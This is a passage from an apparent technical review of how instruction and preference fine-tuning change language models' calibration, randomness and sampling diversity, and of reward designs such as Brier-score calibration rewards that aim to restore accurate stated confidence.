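The results for individual models varied widely around these averages. With a plain prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's error rose only from 0.057 to 0.080, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's rose from 0.062 to 0.384. In all three families, the larger model lost less calibration. Like other comparisons of finished models, this one can't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

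The base models' advantage was also much less useful when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The average error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for instruction-tuned models in the chat format. Pretraining can calibrate the probabilities a model assigns to its answers without teaching it to report them when asked.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found an "ownership bias". Models expressed more confidence in an answer when the chat format presented it as their own instead of the user's. The difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. However, the test asked about all four options for each question, and three of them are wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would have improved the score.

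### Random choices and mixed strategies

Some requests call for a spread of answers. If 1,100 people ask for a random whole number from 0 to 10, about 100 of them should get a 7. A reward that scores one answer at a time can't detect that the model gives 7 to nearly everyone.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave this request to Llama 3.1 and four fine-tuned versions of it, collecting 1,500 valid answers from each. The base model chose 7 slightly more often than other numbers. The fine-tuned versions favoured 7 strongly, as people tend to, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model's. Meta's instruction-tuned version chose 7 most of the time.

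When asked for ten numbers in a row, the fine-tuned models covered the range more evenly but most often repeated none of them. Only about one in 650 random sequences of this kind has no repeats. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as random ones do.

Predictability is a disadvantage against an opponent who can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors, and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places, against a program that had access to their move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

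| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT caused most of the damage in hide and seek, and DPO caused most of it in rock paper scissors. The last stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, changed little. The fine-tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

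### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an even narrower range in GPT-4o. When asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100, the model chose 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 52% of the time. When asked to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A every time.

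The measure of failure was the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the target. This share averaged 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single reply. The 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt stated the target and the model only had to repeat it.

A test on opinion surveys avoids this problem. Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, describing a different person in each prompt and combining the answers. On 100 questions with known results, this method had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked to estimate the overall results directly. For 57% of person-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Real people also answer fairly consistently, so the combined answers' misrepresentation of the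 population is stronger evidence than the model's consistency.

Jang and colleagues also traced the failure through the training of OLMo 2. The average error on five target distributions was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after training with verifiable rewards. An instruction-tuned Mistral model, whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF, also had a higher error than its base model (0.45 against 0.20). SFT on narrow examples can therefore also cause the failure, even without rewards.

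A higher temperature can't easily undo the damage. On some targets, GPT-4o's first choice led its second by 14 nats, so restoring a 70-to-30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the software allows at most 2. In longer outputs, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in 14 models that sensible but unlikely next tokens were mixed in with nonsensical ones, so raising the temperature brings in nonsense along with the missing alternatives.

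### When every sample agrees

Some methods detect a model's mistakes by sampling several answers and treating disagreement among them as a warning. These methods fail when fine-tuning makes the model repeat the same mistake. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so disagreement couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model's uncertainty over individual tokens did slightly better on those questions. It was lower for a right answer than for a wrong one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

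All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version. In one line of Mistral models, the share rose from 0.0% for the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% for a finished Tülu 3 model, so severe collapse isn't inevitable.

These percentages depend heavily on the grouping method. Liu's main method compared pairs of adjacent words, and a method based on meaning raised the 40% to 79%. Comparing words may also exaggerate the difference between base and fine-tuned models, since a rambling base model will phrase the same claim in many ways. Unanimous answers are a problem only when they are wrong, as many are on questions like TruthfulQA's.

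### Rewards that score confidence

A reward for correctness alone gives a lucky guess the same credit as a well-founded answer, and a hesitant mistake the same zero as a confident one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, after each answer. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

z − (q − z)²

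The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40.

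Damani and colleagues prove that a penalty based on the Brier score gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that was 50% sure and reported it accurately would earn −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and claiming no confidence in it.

The table compares the paper's method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), with a reward for correctness alone. Both were used to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs were removed, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

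| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only errors of 0.37 and 0.46 match those of a model that always claims 100% confidence. On HotpotQA, this was still an improvement on the base model, because accuracy had risen so much. RLCR almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA and halved the base model's error elsewhere, though its HotpotQA accuracy was about one point lower than with the correctness-only reward. In a separate maths experiment, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10 and accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9% for the correctness-only reward.

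Prompting helped much less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. If more confident answers tend to be more accurate, an update that makes right answers more common also raises average confidence, which is already too high. However, in their proof, they hold accuracy fixed when they calculate how to improve calibration. A rise in accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so not every update has to involve this conflict. The conflict is also absent at the optimum of Damani and colleagues' reward.

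Training may still go better if the two goals are separate. Ma and colleagues reward the answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. They judge the confidence partly by how often the model succeeds across several attempts at the question, which is a steadier signal than one right or wrong answer. On five maths benchmarks, this reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues also report accuracy 4.3% higher than with RLCR, a larger difference than Damani and colleagues' own experiments would suggest.

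A model can also have a low calibration error without its confidence showing which answers to check, for example if it reports the same confidence every time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar problem in Qwen3-8B. RLCR training reduced the model's calibration error but didn't make its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before that training, fewer than 5% of its stated confidences were below 50%, and reinforcement learning can't reward low confidence that the model almost never expresses.

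Their remedy is a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. The training examples include equal numbers of each target value. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this step improved both calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed similar. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead has the model express confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

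### Which loss is avoidable

Models' *stated* confidence seems to become miscalibrated mainly because the reward doesn't take calibration into account. Models trained only on correctness become overconfident even without human preferences. Changing the reward to account for calibration removes most of the error on the kind of question used in training, but less on unfamiliar questions.

The loss in *sampled* confidence is harder to avoid. If a model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that maximises Damani and colleagues' reward always gives that answer and reports 70% confidence, so 20 samples would all agree. Giving the best answer in only 70% of samples would make agreement reflect confidence again, but the model would then give its second-best answer the other 30% of the time. For factual questions, an accurate stated confidence is a good replacement. For a random number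 or a move in a game, the answers need to vary, so the reward has to apply to a set of answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has a related aim and uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason about distributions of answers.

All these calibration rewards require checkable answers, which excludes much of what preference fine-tuning is for. Researchers can score a model's stated 70% confidence in its answer to a sum, but not in a short story, because a story has no right answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers have not settled what confidence and correctness should mean for open-ended text.
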